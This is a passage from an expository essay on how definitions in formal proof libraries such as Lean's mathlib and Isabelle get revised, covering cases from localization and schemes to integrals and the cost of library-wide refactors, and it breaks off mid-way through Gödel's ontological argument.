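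The rings R[1/f][1/g] and R[1/(fg)] are isomorphic. When R = ℤ, f = 2 and g = 3, both consist of the fractions whose denominators have no prime factors except 2 and 3. For example, 5/12 is written as 5/4 divided by 3 in ℤ[1/2][1/3] and as 15/36 in ℤ[1/6]. In general, the isomorphism sends 1/f to g/(fg) and 1/g to f/(fg), and its inverse sends 1/(fg) to the product of 1/f and 1/g.

But ℤ[1/6] and ℤ[1/2][1/3] are not equal in Lean. An element of ℤ[1/6] is a class of pairs, each consisting of an integer and a power of 6, while an element of ℤ[1/2][1/3] is a class of pairs whose first entry is itself a class of pairs. A theorem about one ring therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other, even though the two obviously match.

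Transferring the result took one line in the Stacks Project but several hundred lines of Lean, because the team had to check that the isomorphisms were compatible with every map in the statement. They expected this to follow from the universal property of localization, which gives maps that preserve addition and multiplication. However, one of the maps in the lemma subtracts one function from another on each overlap, and subtraction does not preserve multiplication. They instead proved that at most one structure-preserving map from R[1/S] to R[1/T] respects the elements of R, so different routes through the diagram agree.

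Proving that Spec R is a scheme still caused a problem. The proof covers Spec R with a single piece, itself, using the identity map ι. For any region U, ι(U) = U, but this equality is only propositional, meaning it has to be proved and doesn't hold by definition, because Lean defines ι(U) as the set of points x such that some u in U equals x. Replacing ι(U) with U inside a larger expression therefore caused type errors. The team got around them, and Barton then pointed out that it would be neater to restrict functions from ι(U) to U, which requires only a proof that U lies inside ι(U).

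When the first proof stalled, the team worked around the fault in its definition and finished the test theorem before replacing the definition and starting again.

### From "the" localization to "a" localization

Buzzard and colleagues blame the trouble on having defined only *the* localization, a particular ring made of particular pairs. What they needed was a predicate, a property that a ring has if it is *a* localization of R at S, whatever its elements are made of. There were at least three equivalent ways to state it:

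- The ring is isomorphic to R[1/S] in a way that respects the elements of R.
- It has the universal property of R[1/S], which involves maps into every possible ring.
- It satisfies three conditions that Neil Strickland proposed, which mention only R, S and the ring itself.

The team chose Strickland's version. A simplified form in current Lean looks like this, with φ as the map from R to the candidate ring T:

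```lean
structure IsLocalizationOf {R T : Type} [CommRing R] [CommRing T]
    (S : Submonoid R) (φ : R →+* T) : Prop where
  invertible : ∀ s ∈ S, IsUnit (φ s)
  fractions  : ∀ t : T, ∃ r : R, ∃ s ∈ S, t * φ s = φ r
  kernel     : ∀ r : R, φ r = 0 ↔ ∃ s ∈ S, s * r = 0
```

T is a localization of R at S if every element of S becomes invertible in T, every element of T is a fraction, and an element of R becomes zero only if some element of S multiplies it to zero. For example, ℤ[1/2][1/3] is a localization of ℤ at the powers of 6. The inverse of 6 is 1/2 divided by 3. A typical element r/(2ᵃ3ᵇ) equals r·3ᵃ·2ᵇ/6ᵃ⁺ᵇ, which is an integer over a power of 6. No integer except 0 becomes zero. Because the lemma was stated for *any* localization, the team could apply it to R[1/fg] without transporting anything.

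Amelia Livingston wrote the new theory of localization, and Ramon Fernández Mir rewrote schemes from scratch for a master's project in 2018–2019. The change removed hundreds of lines. The team had expected Hughes's lemma to be hard to reprove in the more general form, since Hughes had calculated with explicit pairs. It was easy, because the textbook's proof used only the facts about R[1/S] that Strickland had isolated. Examining the proof would have suggested the right definition, much as Lakatos describes, although here the definition was a better way to state a concept that everyone already had.

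### The third definition

The second version worked well enough for Lau to prove further textbook results with it. The team noticed its weakness when they considered moving it into mathlib. It defined sheaves of sets and sheaves of rings separately, so they kept proving the same results for both. Meanwhile, Scott Morrison had built a large category theory library, which had not been mature enough for this purpose in early 2018. Morrison's single definition of a sheaf covers sets, rings and many other kinds of object.

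The team also changed how it constructed the sheaf on Spec R, following Robin Hartshorne's textbook instead of the Stacks Project. On Hartshorne's definition, a function on a region U assigns to each point of U an element of R's localization at that point, and near each point it must equal a single fraction r/s. Such functions clearly glue because the condition is local. The team therefore no longer needed Hughes's lemma for the sheaf property, and instead used it to prove that the functions on the whole of Spec R are exactly R, the sharper test mentioned above.

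The third version went into mathlib, where anyone whose changes break it has to repair it. Buzzard and colleagues say the first two would almost certainly fail to compile with modern versions of Lean. Replacing them was easy because hardly anyone had built on the old definitions, so the team could leave them online and stop maintaining them. Buzzard and colleagues also say that so many iterations are unusual, and that they made the early mistakes because they were beginners with little guidance.

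### The same concept in Isabelle

Buzzard had publicly doubted whether Isabelle/HOL could handle schemes at all. It uses simple type theory, in which a type cannot depend on a value. Lean allows such dependence, so the ring attached to a region U can be its own type, which varies with U. Bordg, Paulson and Li (2021) took up the challenge in *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* and proved the same test theorem, that an affine scheme is a scheme. Their formalization has 7,300 lines, including the commutative algebra and topology it needs.

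The Isabelle formalization does without dependent types by using locales, which are named packages of parameters and assumptions. It represents a ring as a set inside some type, together with operations on that set. Like the third Lean version, it follows Hartshorne, whose formulation avoids the step from R[1/f][1/g] to R[1/fg] in proving that functions glue.

The Lean team also avoided that step by switching textbooks, so the credit does not belong to Isabelle alone. The mismatch between R[1/f][1/g] and R[1/fg] would also appear in ordinary set theory if anyone checked. Some proof assistants have a univalence axiom, which lets users treat isomorphic rings as equal. Buzzard and colleagues argue that this would have matched up the rings, but the team would still have had to show that the maps between them matched. By contrast, the problem with ι(U) = U came from Lean's type theory, and the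 duplicated sheaves came from the state of its library in 2018.

In Gusakov's *Refining definitions for formalization* (2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Winston Yin similarly distinguished expressing a concept in dependent type theory from finding the best way to implement that expression in Lean. Patrick Massot added that Lean usually forces people to clean up definitions, which end up nicer than the ones on paper. That fits localization quite well. Strickland's conditions are easier to use than the textbook construction, though no truer, and mathematicians could adopt them on paper as well.

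Isabelle's main algebra library dates from 1999, and Bordg and colleagues say it is well known among users that it needs rebuilding from scratch. The library represented algebraic structures as records, a data format that could not inherit from two parents. As a result, its definition of an abelian group requires the structure of a ring, even though an abelian group needs only addition. Clemens Ballarin had shown in an experiment that locales without records handle these structures smoothly. Bordg and colleagues built on that experiment instead of the official library, and they wrote a new topology library although Isabelle already had two.

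This comes closer to lock-in than anything in the history of schemes in Lean. Users knew of a fault and of a better design, but the old definitions were still there after two decades. This was probably because replacing them would have taken so much work, though the outcome would look much the same from outside if nobody had felt responsible for rebuilding the library. The newcomers could use better definitions, but doing so would add to the overlapping libraries that already confused people.

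### Graphs, matroids and functions of matrices

The concept of a graph is much simpler than that of a scheme: some vertices, and a relation that says which pairs are joined. Mathlib's definition from around 2020 made the vertices a type. Gusakov and colleagues explain why they came to prefer a set of vertices inside a larger type. In simplified form, the two designs are:

```lean
structure GraphOnType (V : Type) where
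  Adj      : V → V → Prop
  symm     : ∀ x y, Adj x y → Adj y x
  loopless : ∀ x, ¬ Adj x x

structure GraphInType (V : Type) where
  verts    : Set V
  Adj      : V → V → Prop
  mem      : ∀ x y, Adj x y → x ∈ verts
  symm     : ∀ x y, Adj x y → Adj y x
  loopless : ∀ x, ¬ Adj x x
```

If one deletes c from a triangle with vertices a, b and c, the first design requires a new type for the vertices of the smaller graph. Each element of this type is an old vertex packaged with a proof that it is not c. The vertex a therefore has a different type in each graph, and one needs a conversion even to state that the two are the same. Mathlib had a separate definition of a subgraph with a set of vertices, but to apply a theorem about graphs to a subgraph, users had to turn that set into a type, which brought the problem back. Proofs in graph theory constantly involve deleting vertices and contracting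 or subdividing edges, so they need many such conversions.

In the second design, the smaller graph's vertices are still elements of V, and only `verts` has changed. This design needs an extra condition, `mem`, which requires that only members of the vertex set have neighbours. Users have to keep proving that vertices belong to the set, although automation can do much of this. Gusakov and colleagues judge the design worth the extra work.

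In May 2025 mathlib had a new definition, `Graph`, that represents both vertices and edges as sets and allows several edges between the same two vertices. Mathlib kept the older definition alongside it. It also had a definition of directed graphs, added in 2024, that follows the older pattern of representing vertices as a type. The new `Graph` resembles a definition that C.-T. Chou published in 1994 for HOL, a proof assistant based on simple type theory, though the Lean users reached theirs independently. Users of two different proof assistants found that sets suit graphs, which suggests that the preference comes partly from what graph theorists do with graphs. The difficulty of using a type instead comes from Lean, where moving from a set to a type is awkward.

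Formalizers had already learned the same lesson from matroids. A matroid generalizes linear independence, and consists of a ground set and a rule for which subsets are independent. Matroid theorists routinely delete and contract elements, so making the ground set a type causes the same trouble as with graphs. Matroids also have many equivalent definitions, some in terms of independent sets and others in terms of bases, the maximal independent sets. Mathlib's definition includes both notions and a condition that links them, which is redundant but gives later authors direct access to either. Users can start from whichever axioms suit them, and separate constructors supply the rest of the definition. From the outset, the definition also covers infinite matroids, for which the usual finite axioms are not enough.

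The continuous functional calculus applies a function to something like a matrix. For example, applying the square root to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 9 gives one with entries 2 and 3. Anatole Dedecker and Jireh Loreaux, whose work Gusakov and colleagues describe, first defined it as textbooks do, for functions defined only on the spectrum of the element (for a matrix, its set of eigenvalues). This was correct but clumsy, because to use an ordinary function on the complex numbers, users had to restrict it to the spectrum and attach a proof that the restriction was continuous. It was awkward even to state that applying f and then g is the same as applying their composition.

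They then wrapped this definition in one that accepts any function and returns 0, which Lean users call a junk value, if the conditions fail. This keeps statements short, but someone who proves that a result is 0 must check that it isn't 0 merely because the conditions failed. Later versions covered real as well as complex functions and a wider range of algebras, including matrices. The last version only asserts that a suitable map exists. Asserting existence is enough because the map is unique in the cases that matter, and it avoids conflicts in Lean between two maps that are equal but not definitionally equal.

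### Watching people change their minds

Histories like these come from people who finished a project and thought it worth writing about. Two studies instead recorded users during ordinary work. For *REPLICA*, Ringer, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues (2020) built a tool that logs what users send to Coq (now Rocq) and collected a month of data, enough to reconstruct hundreds of sessions. *Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021) adds that the participants were eight proof engineers, people who write and maintain proofs about software, ranging from intermediate to expert.

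Many of their changes were repetitive. One expert wrapped two arguments of a lemma in a constructor called `Val`, then made similar changes to ten other definitions and lemmas. In 75% of cases, when a proof broke, the participants fixed it by going back to something above the proof, such as a specification. But the `Val` change broke five lemmas, and the expert gave up on the proofs of four of them. It isn't clear from a month's log whether that was a considered decision or a postponement.

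Ringer argues that good abstractions do not fully solve this problem, because people have to choose them before knowing what will change. This seriously limits the advice to hide definitions behind an interface. An interface protects the work that depends on it only from changes its author anticipated, and changes to a young theory are hard to anticipate.

In *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025) watched 30 people work on their own projects for about an hour each, 15 using Rocq and 15 using Lean. The participants explained what they were doing as they worked and were interviewed afterwards. Fourteen realized in the middle of a proof that they should revise the specification, which includes both definitions and the statements of lemmas. Two of them had reached a case in Lean that required proving something plainly false, and each traced the problem to an error in a lemma's statement.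 Another spent half an hour rewriting a statement, returning to the proof each time to see how far it got.

One Rocq user deliberately started proving a statement without some of the assumptions it needed, waiting for them to "jump out". This is Lakatos's method, with a computer helping to find the flaws. Another user proved a complicated lemma before the simpler one it relied on, to check early that the complicated statement was right.

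Thirteen participants worried that later changes might break their proofs. One Lean user replaced a step that depended on the inner workings of a definition with a lemma from its interface. A Rocq user said that moving between equivalent versions of a definition, which is easy on paper, can take real work in a proof assistant. A Lean user valued the way Lean turned intuitions into proper definitions, but had avoided a coinductive definition partly because Lean supported that kind poorly. The same user thought Lean's support was often a good guide, since the Lean community tends to support what mathematicians commonly use. It is a much less reliable guide for a theory that has no common usage yet.

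Neither study measures how often people replace central definitions. Shi and colleagues encouraged participants to work on proofs rather than set up definitions, so they probably saw fewer changes to definitions than they would have in a typical week. An hour is also too short to see a definition become entrenched. The two studies do show that many users revise what they are trying to prove because a proof has gone wrong, which is the mechanism that people who favour formalizing early rely on.

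### What kind of revisions these were

| Revision | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Functions on D(f): from R[1/f] to dividing by everything nonzero on the region | Equivalent redefinition | The rings are isomorphic |
| From *the* localization to *a* localization | Generalization | The predicate covers the old ring and every isomorphic copy |
| Schemes as ringed spaces, then as locally ringed spaces | Equivalent redefinition | Every space that looks locally like an affine scheme qualifies under both |
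| The sheaf on Spec R: from the Stacks Project's construction to Hartshorne's | Equivalent redefinition | Both give the same functions |
| From sheaves of sets and rings to sheaves in a category | Generalization | One definition covers both old cases and more |
| Graphs: from a type of vertices to a set inside a type, then several edges | Generalization | The old graphs are special cases |
| Matroids: a set inside a type, with bases and independent sets together | Equivalent redefinition, extended to infinite matroids | On finite sets the axioms describe the same objects |
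| Functional calculus: any function accepted, then more algebras | Generalization | The old cases keep their values |

None of these is a change of concept. The corrections to faulty statements that Shi and colleagues observed come closest, because the old and new versions disagreed about some cases, but the users had mostly written down something they didn't mean.

Because the mathematics was already settled, each team knew what it was trying to formalize and how to interpret failure. When the proof that affine schemes are schemes stalled, the team knew the result was true, so the fault had to lie in how they had set things up. If a proof about agents stalls, the definition may be clumsy or capture the wrong idea, or the theorem may be false, and researchers have no textbook to check.

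## Changing definitions that much of mathlib already uses

Buzzard's group could throw away two definitions of a scheme because hardly anything depended on them, but much of mathlib depends on its basic definitions. Rothgang (2025), in *Growing mathlib*, reports that the library grew from 140,000 lines of code in 2020 to about 2 million in October 2025, with 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions (many generated automatically by Lean). Contributors also try to share definitions across subjects. Calculus and Galois theory, for instance, use the same linear maps, as Gouëzel (2022) notes in *A formalization of the change of variables formula for integrals in mathlib*, so a change to them affects both subjects. Even so, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, call generalizations and refactors "exceedingly common".

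### What breaks, and when

Suppose a contributor wants to change a definition that hundreds of files use. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The contributor edits the definition in a separate copy of the library, called a branch. The lemmas just below it stop compiling, because their proofs unfold the old definition. These lemmas are the interface, so the contributor has to reprove them before doing anything else.
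2. Files that used only the interface compile again without edits, as long as the lemmas still have the same statements.
3. Files that looked inside the definition fail, and someone has to repair them. Lean can compile a file only after checking everything the file imports, so some errors stay hidden until the contributor has fixed earlier ones.
4. Meanwhile, other people keep adding to the library, and some of their new code may look inside the old definition too.
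5. When everything compiles, the contributor submits the change as a pull request, which is a proposal that others review. A maintainer can merge it only if the whole library passes its tests.
6. Outside projects that use mathlib fail later, when they update to the new version.

Changing a definition can break a proof even if the proof never unfolds any definitions. Lean's `simp` command simplifies an expression using lemmas the library has marked for that purpose. If the refactor changes those lemmas, `simp` may leave a slightly different expression, and the next step may fail because it was written for the old one. Mathlib has a program that warns people when their proofs depend on the exact form of `simp`'s output in this way.

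Mathlib uses deprecation warnings to help outside projects adapt to changes. When contributors rename a theorem, they keep the old name for several months, and anyone who uses it sees a warning that gives the new one. They do something similar when they move files. Baanen and colleagues say that the vast majority of adjustments are simple ones like these, and prototype tools can already make the replacements automatically.

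But a deprecation warning is attached to a name, so if a definition keeps its name and changes its meaning, there is no old name to attach the warning to. Lean's own library, for example, redefined `String.take` to return a different type of object. Code that expected the old type at least gets an error. If a definition's type also stays the same, there may be no error.

### A refactor with invented numbers

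The numbers in this example are invented, but they show what the amount of work depends on. Suppose a contributor changes a definition that 400 files use. Its interface has 30 lemmas, and 40 of the files depend on the definition's details instead of using only those lemmas. Reproving a lemma takes 20 minutes, and repairing one of the 40 files takes half an hour. If the lemmas' statements stay the same, the other 360 files need no changes, and the contributor spends 10 hours on the lemmas and 20 hours on the 40 files, for a total of 30 hours.

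Now suppose that six of the 30 lemmas need an extra hypothesis, and that half of the 360 other files use at least one of those six. If it takes 15 minutes to supply the hypothesis in each of those 180 files, that adds 45 hours, and the total rises to 75. Most of that time is now spent on files that had nothing wrong with them. In some of them the hypothesis won't be available, so their theorems will need it too, and anything that uses those theorems will then have the same problem.

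These figures assume that nobody else changes the library during the repair. If a volunteer repairs ten files a month while other people add five new ones that rely on the internal details of the old definition, clearing the 40 files takes eight months instead of four. If other people add ten a month, the volunteer never finishes.

When a new definition changes the concept, existing lemmas can become false. For each theorem that relied on one, someone who understands what the theorem was for has to decide whether to drop it, restate it or keep it for the old notion. These decisions may be a bigger problem than the hours of work the change takes.

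### Separating order from algebra

In an ordered commutative monoid, such as the natural numbers under addition, adding the same thing to both sides of an inequality preserves it. Mathlib used to define an ordered commutative monoid as a single package containing the operation, the order and the rule that connects them. It needed separate packages for linearly ordered commutative monoids, ordered commutative groups and linearly ordered commutative groups. With five kinds of algebraic structure and three kinds of order, this design can require 15 packages.

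Yuyang Zhao split the packages into parts. A theorem that used to assume one thing about M now assumes three:

```lean
-- before
[OrderedCommMonoid M]
-- after
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

To turn this into a theorem about ordered groups, one replaces `CommMonoid` with `CommGroup` and leaves the rest alone.

The main reason for the change was speed. When someone applies a theorem about multiplication to a type, Lean searches for evidence that the type has the right structure, and that search used to go through all the ordered packages as well as the plain ones. Since the split, Lean runs smaller searches and cancels the rest if one fails. Baanen and colleagues report that these searches took 20% less time and that the whole library compiled 6% faster. The old design suited Lean 3 but became a worse choice when mathlib moved to Lean 4, so a definition can become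 a bad one even when the mathematics hasn't changed.

This redefinition was equivalent, since the ordered monoids are the same as before, but it changed the assumptions of theorems throughout the library, which is the laborious case in the invented example. In Lau's *Philosophical question* (2025), an online discussion among mathlib contributors that June, Kevin Buzzard recalled reviewing and merging the change a couple of months earlier and called it "a gigantic PR touching hundreds of files". Rothgang still listed the wider work of splitting such packages as in progress that October.

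The new design also made it easier to ask whether a given ring *could* be ordered, as Artie Khovanov, another contributor, wanted to do. The question is awkward to express when the order comes packaged with the ring, but the new design makes the order a separate assumption.

### FunLike and an older mistake

Mathlib has many kinds of homomorphism, or structure-preserving map, such as those between monoids and those between rings. The equation f(xy) = f(x)f(y) holds for most of them. To avoid proving its consequences separately for each kind, mathlib has classes such as `MonoidHomClass`, which covers every type of map that respects multiplication. A more basic class, `FunLike`, requires only that the members of a type can be applied to arguments, as functions can.

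`MonoidHomClass` and its relatives used to contain `FunLike`. If someone wrote `f x` and `f` was not function-like, Lean would search all these classes, and the algebraic structures they mention, before giving up. Anne Baanen took `FunLike` out and made it a separate assumption. Mathlib's documentation page *Typeclass for a type F* explains that this makes it easy to establish that a type is *not* function-like. According to Baanen and colleagues, searches for structure became 33% faster, and building the library took 19% fewer processor instructions. They measure both this change and Zhao's by compile time, and do not report how many hours of work the changes took.

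*Mathlib's morphism hierarchy* (Loreaux 2025) describes another fault in the wider design. Early guidelines recommended a class for each kind of map, together with an automatic conversion from members of the class to that kind of map. Contributors, including Loreaux, then wrote definitions that accept any member of a class, so each was really a family of definitions. One example is the kernel of a ring homomorphism, meaning the elements it sends to zero. An algebra homomorphism f also respects the ring operations, so one can take its kernel directly or convert f to a ring homomorphism first. Both give the same set, but Lean doesn't treat the two expressions as trivially equal, so users need extra lemmas to rewrite one as the other.

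The maintainers and reviewers decided to undo this in four steps: stop writing such definitions, change the existing ones, give the conversions standard names, and stop applying them automatically. Kenny Lau counted 13 definitions that used the class for ring homomorphisms, and eight of them needed changing. Lau found 91 classes in all, and joked that repairing ten definitions per class, at one a day, would take three years.

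Yaël Dillies already had a pull request that attempted three of the steps at once, because working this way automatically showed which definitions needed updating. Loreaux replied that such a pull request would be nearly impossible to review. In December 2025, Meiburg's *LinearMap.ker / range not taking FunLike* took up just one item on the list. In January 2026, Buzzard, who was working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described a painful proof in which a map had to be converted to another kind and back, and asked whether the planned refactor would help.

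Mathlib's contributors knew of a fault and agreed on how to fix it, but lived with it in the meantime. This will have been a slow repair if they finish and lock-in if they give up, though so far the two have felt much the same to people using the library.

### A redundant operation in every group

Every abelian group is also a module over the integers, which means that one can multiply its elements by whole numbers, so 3·x is x + x + x. A general rule can supply this multiplication for any abelian group. But the integers already have their own multiplication, so when x is itself an integer, n·x can mean either repeated addition or the ordinary product. Although the two are easy to prove equal, they are not definitionally equal, so Lean rejects expressions in which one side uses repeated addition and the other uses the product.

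Gouëzel reports that an issue of this sort came up in tensor products during the liquid tensor experiment, and that mathlib changed the definition of a group because of it. The documentation page Mathlib's *Ordered monoids* lists the extra parts that an additive monoid now has, which in simplified form are:

```lean
nsmul      : ℕ → M → M
nsmul_zero : ∀ x, nsmul 0 x = 0
nsmul_succ : ∀ n x, nsmul (n + 1) x = nsmul n x + x
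```

By induction, the two conditions force `nsmul n x` to be x added to itself n times, so the definition covers the same monoids as before. A textbook would leave `nsmul` out because it adds no information. But whoever proves that the integers form a group can now define `nsmul` as ordinary multiplication, which makes the two readings of n·x agree by definition. Groups need a similar operation for negative multiples.

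Mathlib's definition of a group needed revision several years into the library's life because people had started using it for advanced work. The definition was mathematically correct and is one of the best understood in mathematics. A new theory written in Lean will probably need revisions of this kind too, in addition to corrections to its ideas.

### An integral that came out as zero

Mathlib's definition of the integral has changed more seriously. The first definition gave the integral of any non-measurable function the junk value 0. Measurability is a mild condition, and functions that fail it are hard to construct. Gouëzel explains that the definition worked well until contributors formalized the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of g over [a, b] is f(b) − f(a) if g is continuous on [a, b] and is the derivative of f there.

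Suppose f(x) = x, so that g is 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose g is not measurable outside that interval. The integral of g from 0 to 1 should be 1 − 0 = 1. Mathlib's definition gave 0 because it required g to be measurable on the whole line, not just on that interval, so the theorem was false as stated.

Contributors first worked around this by adding the assumption that g is measurable everywhere. Later they changed the definition so that a function has the same integral as any measurable function it agrees with except on a set of measure zero. On the interval from 0 to 1, g agrees in this way with a function that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so its integral over the interval is now 1. A third version extended the integral to functions with values in larger spaces, which complex analysis and spectral theory sometimes require.

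Of the changes to widely used definitions described here, this one comes closest to a change of concept. The old and new integrals have the same name and type but give different values for the same g. A lemma stating that every non-measurable function has integral 0 would have become false, and a theorem that merely mentioned the integral could have changed slightly in meaning without causing an error. The change was manageable because everyone already knew the right answer was 1.

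In one respect, the history supports the argument for starting early. Gouëzel says that people working only on measure theory would not have noticed the need for the change, which arose because calculus also used the integral. Gouëzel concludes that definitions should be driven by the theorems they enable, including theorems in other fields, and that nobody should be afraid to refactor a core definition.

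### Independence through Markov kernels

Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. They are conditionally independent, given some information, if the same is true of their probabilities given that information. For example, suppose someone picks one of two pairs of coins at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands heads 90% of the time in one pair and 10% of the time in the other. Given the pair, the tosses are independent, so the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first pair and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the second. If the pair is unknown, each coin lands heads half the time, but the probability of two heads is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence would require.

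Most facts about independence have a conditional twin, so a library could easily end up proving everything twice. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, avoids this with a more general definition. A Markov kernel κ assigns a probability distribution κ(t) to each point t, subject to a technical condition. In the example, t is the chosen pair and κ(t) is the distribution of the two tosses. Events A and B are independent with respect to κ and a measure μ on the points t if, for μ-almost every t,

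κ(t)(A ∩ B) = κ(t)(A) · κ(t)(B).

This is ordinary independence if there is only one possible t, and conditional independence if κ(t) is the distribution given the available information. Degenne proves each lemma once for kernels, then restates it for these two notions with one-line proofs.

For ordinary independence, the new definition is equivalent to the usual one. For conditional independence it is narrower, because the kernel that represents the available information is guaranteed to exist only in standard Borel spaces, which include most spaces used in applied mathematics. Degenne accepts the narrower definition for convenience and says the choice could be revisited if someone needs more generality.

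A smaller example in the same paper is more relevant to unsettled theories. A random variable X is sub-Gaussian if, for some constant c, the average of e^(uX) is at most e^(cu²/2) for every number u, so extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve. Textbooks almost never spell out a conditional version, so Degenne had no standard definition to copy. The first definition required e^(uX) to have a finite average under κ(t) for almost every t. This seemed natural because the inequality makes no sense without a finite average.

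Degenne found the problem when trying to prove a lemma about processes that unfold in stages. If X is sub-Gaussian at one stage and Y is sub-Gaussian at the next, X + Y should be too. The condition was too weak to prove this, so Degenne replaced it with a stronger one that requires the average over all values of t together to be finite. A failed proof exposed a fault in a new definition, as people who favour starting early would predict. But the fault was in a technical condition, and Degenne already knew that the lemma should hold.

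### Refactors that stall

Lau had started the June 2025 discussion by asking about definitions so widely used that a pull request to change them would be "literally impossible". Lau's examples were polynomials, which some users wanted to compute with, and a condition in the definition of an elliptic curve. Buzzard disagreed, and gave the separation of order from algebra as proof that such changes were possible. Matthew Ballard, a mathlib maintainer, agreed with Buzzard but said the "activation energy" was high, and thought that a similar separation of analysis from algebra hadn't begun.

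Lau suggested adding the new definition beside the old one and gradually moving dependents to it. A tag could stop people from using the old definition in new work. Damiano Testa objected that nobody can guarantee the move will ever finish. If the people doing it run out of time halfway, nobody can develop the old version or is developing the new one, which is worse than not starting. Oliver Nash's objection, that parallel definitions multiply the versions of every lemma, applies even if the work continues.

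Testa was speaking from experience with `AddMonoidAlgebra`, which generalizes polynomials. A polynomial such as 3 + 5x² has coefficient 3 at exponent 0, 5 at exponent 2 and zero elsewhere. `AddMonoidAlgebra` also allows exponents from other number systems, such as the integers, which permit terms like x⁻¹. Mathlib defined it as `Finsupp`, the type of functions that give each exponent a coefficient and are zero at all but finitely many exponents. But polynomials and coefficient functions multiply differently. The square of 3 + 5x² is 9 + 30x² + 25x⁴, whereas squaring each coefficient separately gives 9 + 25x². Because the two types are the same by definition, someone writing a proof can switch between them without noticing.

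Testa (2024), in *Separate `Finsupp` from `AddMonoidAlgebra`*, proposed putting the function in a wrapper:

```lean
-- existing definition
def AddMonoidAlgebra := G →₀ k
-- proposed definition
structure AddMonoidAlgebra where ofFinsupp ::
  toFinsupp : G →₀ k
```

The mathematics stays the same, but conversions between the two types have to be explicit in proofs. Buzzard predicted that some proofs would break because they relied on abuse of the definition, and thought that might be a good thing.

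Testa suggested the change in February 2024. Mathlib's additive and multiplicative versions of the definition turned out to be too entangled to change one alone, so by May Testa was writing a program to generate one from the other before splitting anything (*merge Add-MonoidAlgebra*, 2024). Xavier Généreux, who was working on a more general kind of algebra, had meanwhile rewritten it to match the planned change, and asked whether the change was still going to happen. In June 2025 Testa admitted to starting the change a few times and never finishing it.

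Dillies took over and, in *Redefining polynomial* (2025), planned to seal off the contents of the monoid algebra first and then redefine polynomials as a special case of it. In Luna's *Polynomial and PolynomialModule* (2025), Eric Wieser pointed out that mathlib had once defined polynomials that way, so the plan would partly reverse an earlier refactor. In January 2026 Dillies reported steady progress on the monoid algebra but "a long way to go", and polynomials had to wait.

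Related work also slowed. In *MVPolynomial requires CommSemiring*, Coram (2026) asked why polynomials in several variables were defined only over number systems with commutative multiplication. Nobody saw a reason for the restriction, and Buzzard thought the definition should be easy to generalize. Eleven days later, Coram found the change "a lot more work than expected" and was thinking of leaving it to Dillies's refactor. Wieser thought people had tried this many years before.

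### Hiding the definition first

In the June 2025 discussion, a contributor named Raghuram proposed a different order, in which contributors would first make sure that the interface doesn't expose how the definition works, merge any repairs this requires, and only then swap the definition. Otherwise, Raghuram argued, new code that relies on the old definition keeps adding to what the refactor has to fix.

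In the invented example, this means repairing the 40 files while the old definition is still in place. Each repair can go into the library separately, and the final swap then affects only the definition and its 30 lemmas. The work still takes about 30 hours in total, but a volunteer who gives up after 15 files leaves the library slightly better than before, which addresses much of Testa's worry.

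The monoid algebra refactor has moved in this direction. Mathlib's *Monoid algebras*, a documentation page from 2026, still gives the old definition. It also provides `coeff`, which extracts an element's coefficients, and `ofCoeff`, which builds an element from them, with a note to contributors to use both more widely. Under the old definition these functions do nothing, since an element already is its coefficients. After the change, `ofCoeff` will add the wrapper and `coeff` will remove it, and proofs that use them should still work.

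Hiding a definition behind lemmas works if the new definition satisfies the same lemmas, as an equivalent redefinition does and a generalization often does. But in a young theory the concept itself may change, and then some of the lemmas are false. If people have spent months making every file depend on those lemmas, they have tied the library more closely to the old concept. Ringer's point that people have to choose an interface before they know what will change applies most strongly to changes of this kind.

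### The people who do the repairs

Gouëzel wrote in 2022 that mathlib could refactor freely because everything was in one place and few outsiders used it. He warned that refactoring would be harder for more mature projects, and that once mathlib reached a critical size it would need other strategies to give outside projects some stability. Outside projects now include work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the prime number theorem, Brownian motion and toric varieties, according to Rothgang, who names constant change as a challenge for users. A project can avoid these changes by staying on an old version of mathlib, but Baanen and colleagues point out that if it falls too far behind, it may be unable to contribute its results back to mathlib.

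The number of people who can approve changes has grown much more slowly than the library. Gouëzel counted 25 maintainers in 2022. Rothgang counted 26 in October 2025, while Baanen and colleagues put the number at around 30 that year. Most also have teaching, administrative or supervision duties. About 1,500 pull requests were open in 2025, or more than 50 for each maintainer. Other experienced members also review pull requests, and had approved about a third of those recently merged before a maintainer did. Even so, one refactor of uniform spaces (a part of topology), which added 787 lines and removed 600, had no approvals after 75 days in review.

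The community can move quickly when everyone works on the same change. Lean 4 cannot run Lean 3 code, so contributors had to convert the entire library, and they ported about a million lines in ten months. To save time, they marked problems with notes and moved on. There were well over 5,000 of these notes in 2023, and about 1,500 remained two years later. A weekly report counts such leftovers, and Baanen and colleagues admit that people tend to fix what the report counts. The report doesn't include awkward definitions that nobody has marked.

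For the same reason, it is hard to say how common lock-in is in mathlib. If someone finds a poor definition, estimates how much work it would take to replace and decides to keep it, there is usually no pull request to count. Ballard's remark about analysis and algebra is a rare mention of a refactor that may never have started. Successful refactors are easier to find, and most of them left the underlying mathematical ideas unchanged.

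A library about agents or counterfactuals would have far fewer files to repair, but probably also far fewer people to repair them and nobody like Buzzard to review hundreds of files at once. Repairing forty files is a modest job for mathlib's contributors, but it could take two researchers who write Lean in their spare time much of a year.

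## What formalizing has exposed in unsettled theories, and what it has missed

Mathlib's contributors could repair the integral because they already knew the answer should be 1. When a theory is still changing, a formalization may expose a bad proof, a hidden assumption or a bad definition, and people may disagree about which they have found.

### An essence of everything

Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, written down in 1970, is meant to prove that God exists. It uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and rests on the notion of a positive property, which Gödel constrained with axioms instead of defining. Roughly, three of the axioms are:

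- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

A being is God-like if it has every positive property. To define necessary existence, Gödel first defined an essence. A property φ is an essence of x if

∀ψ (ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y))),

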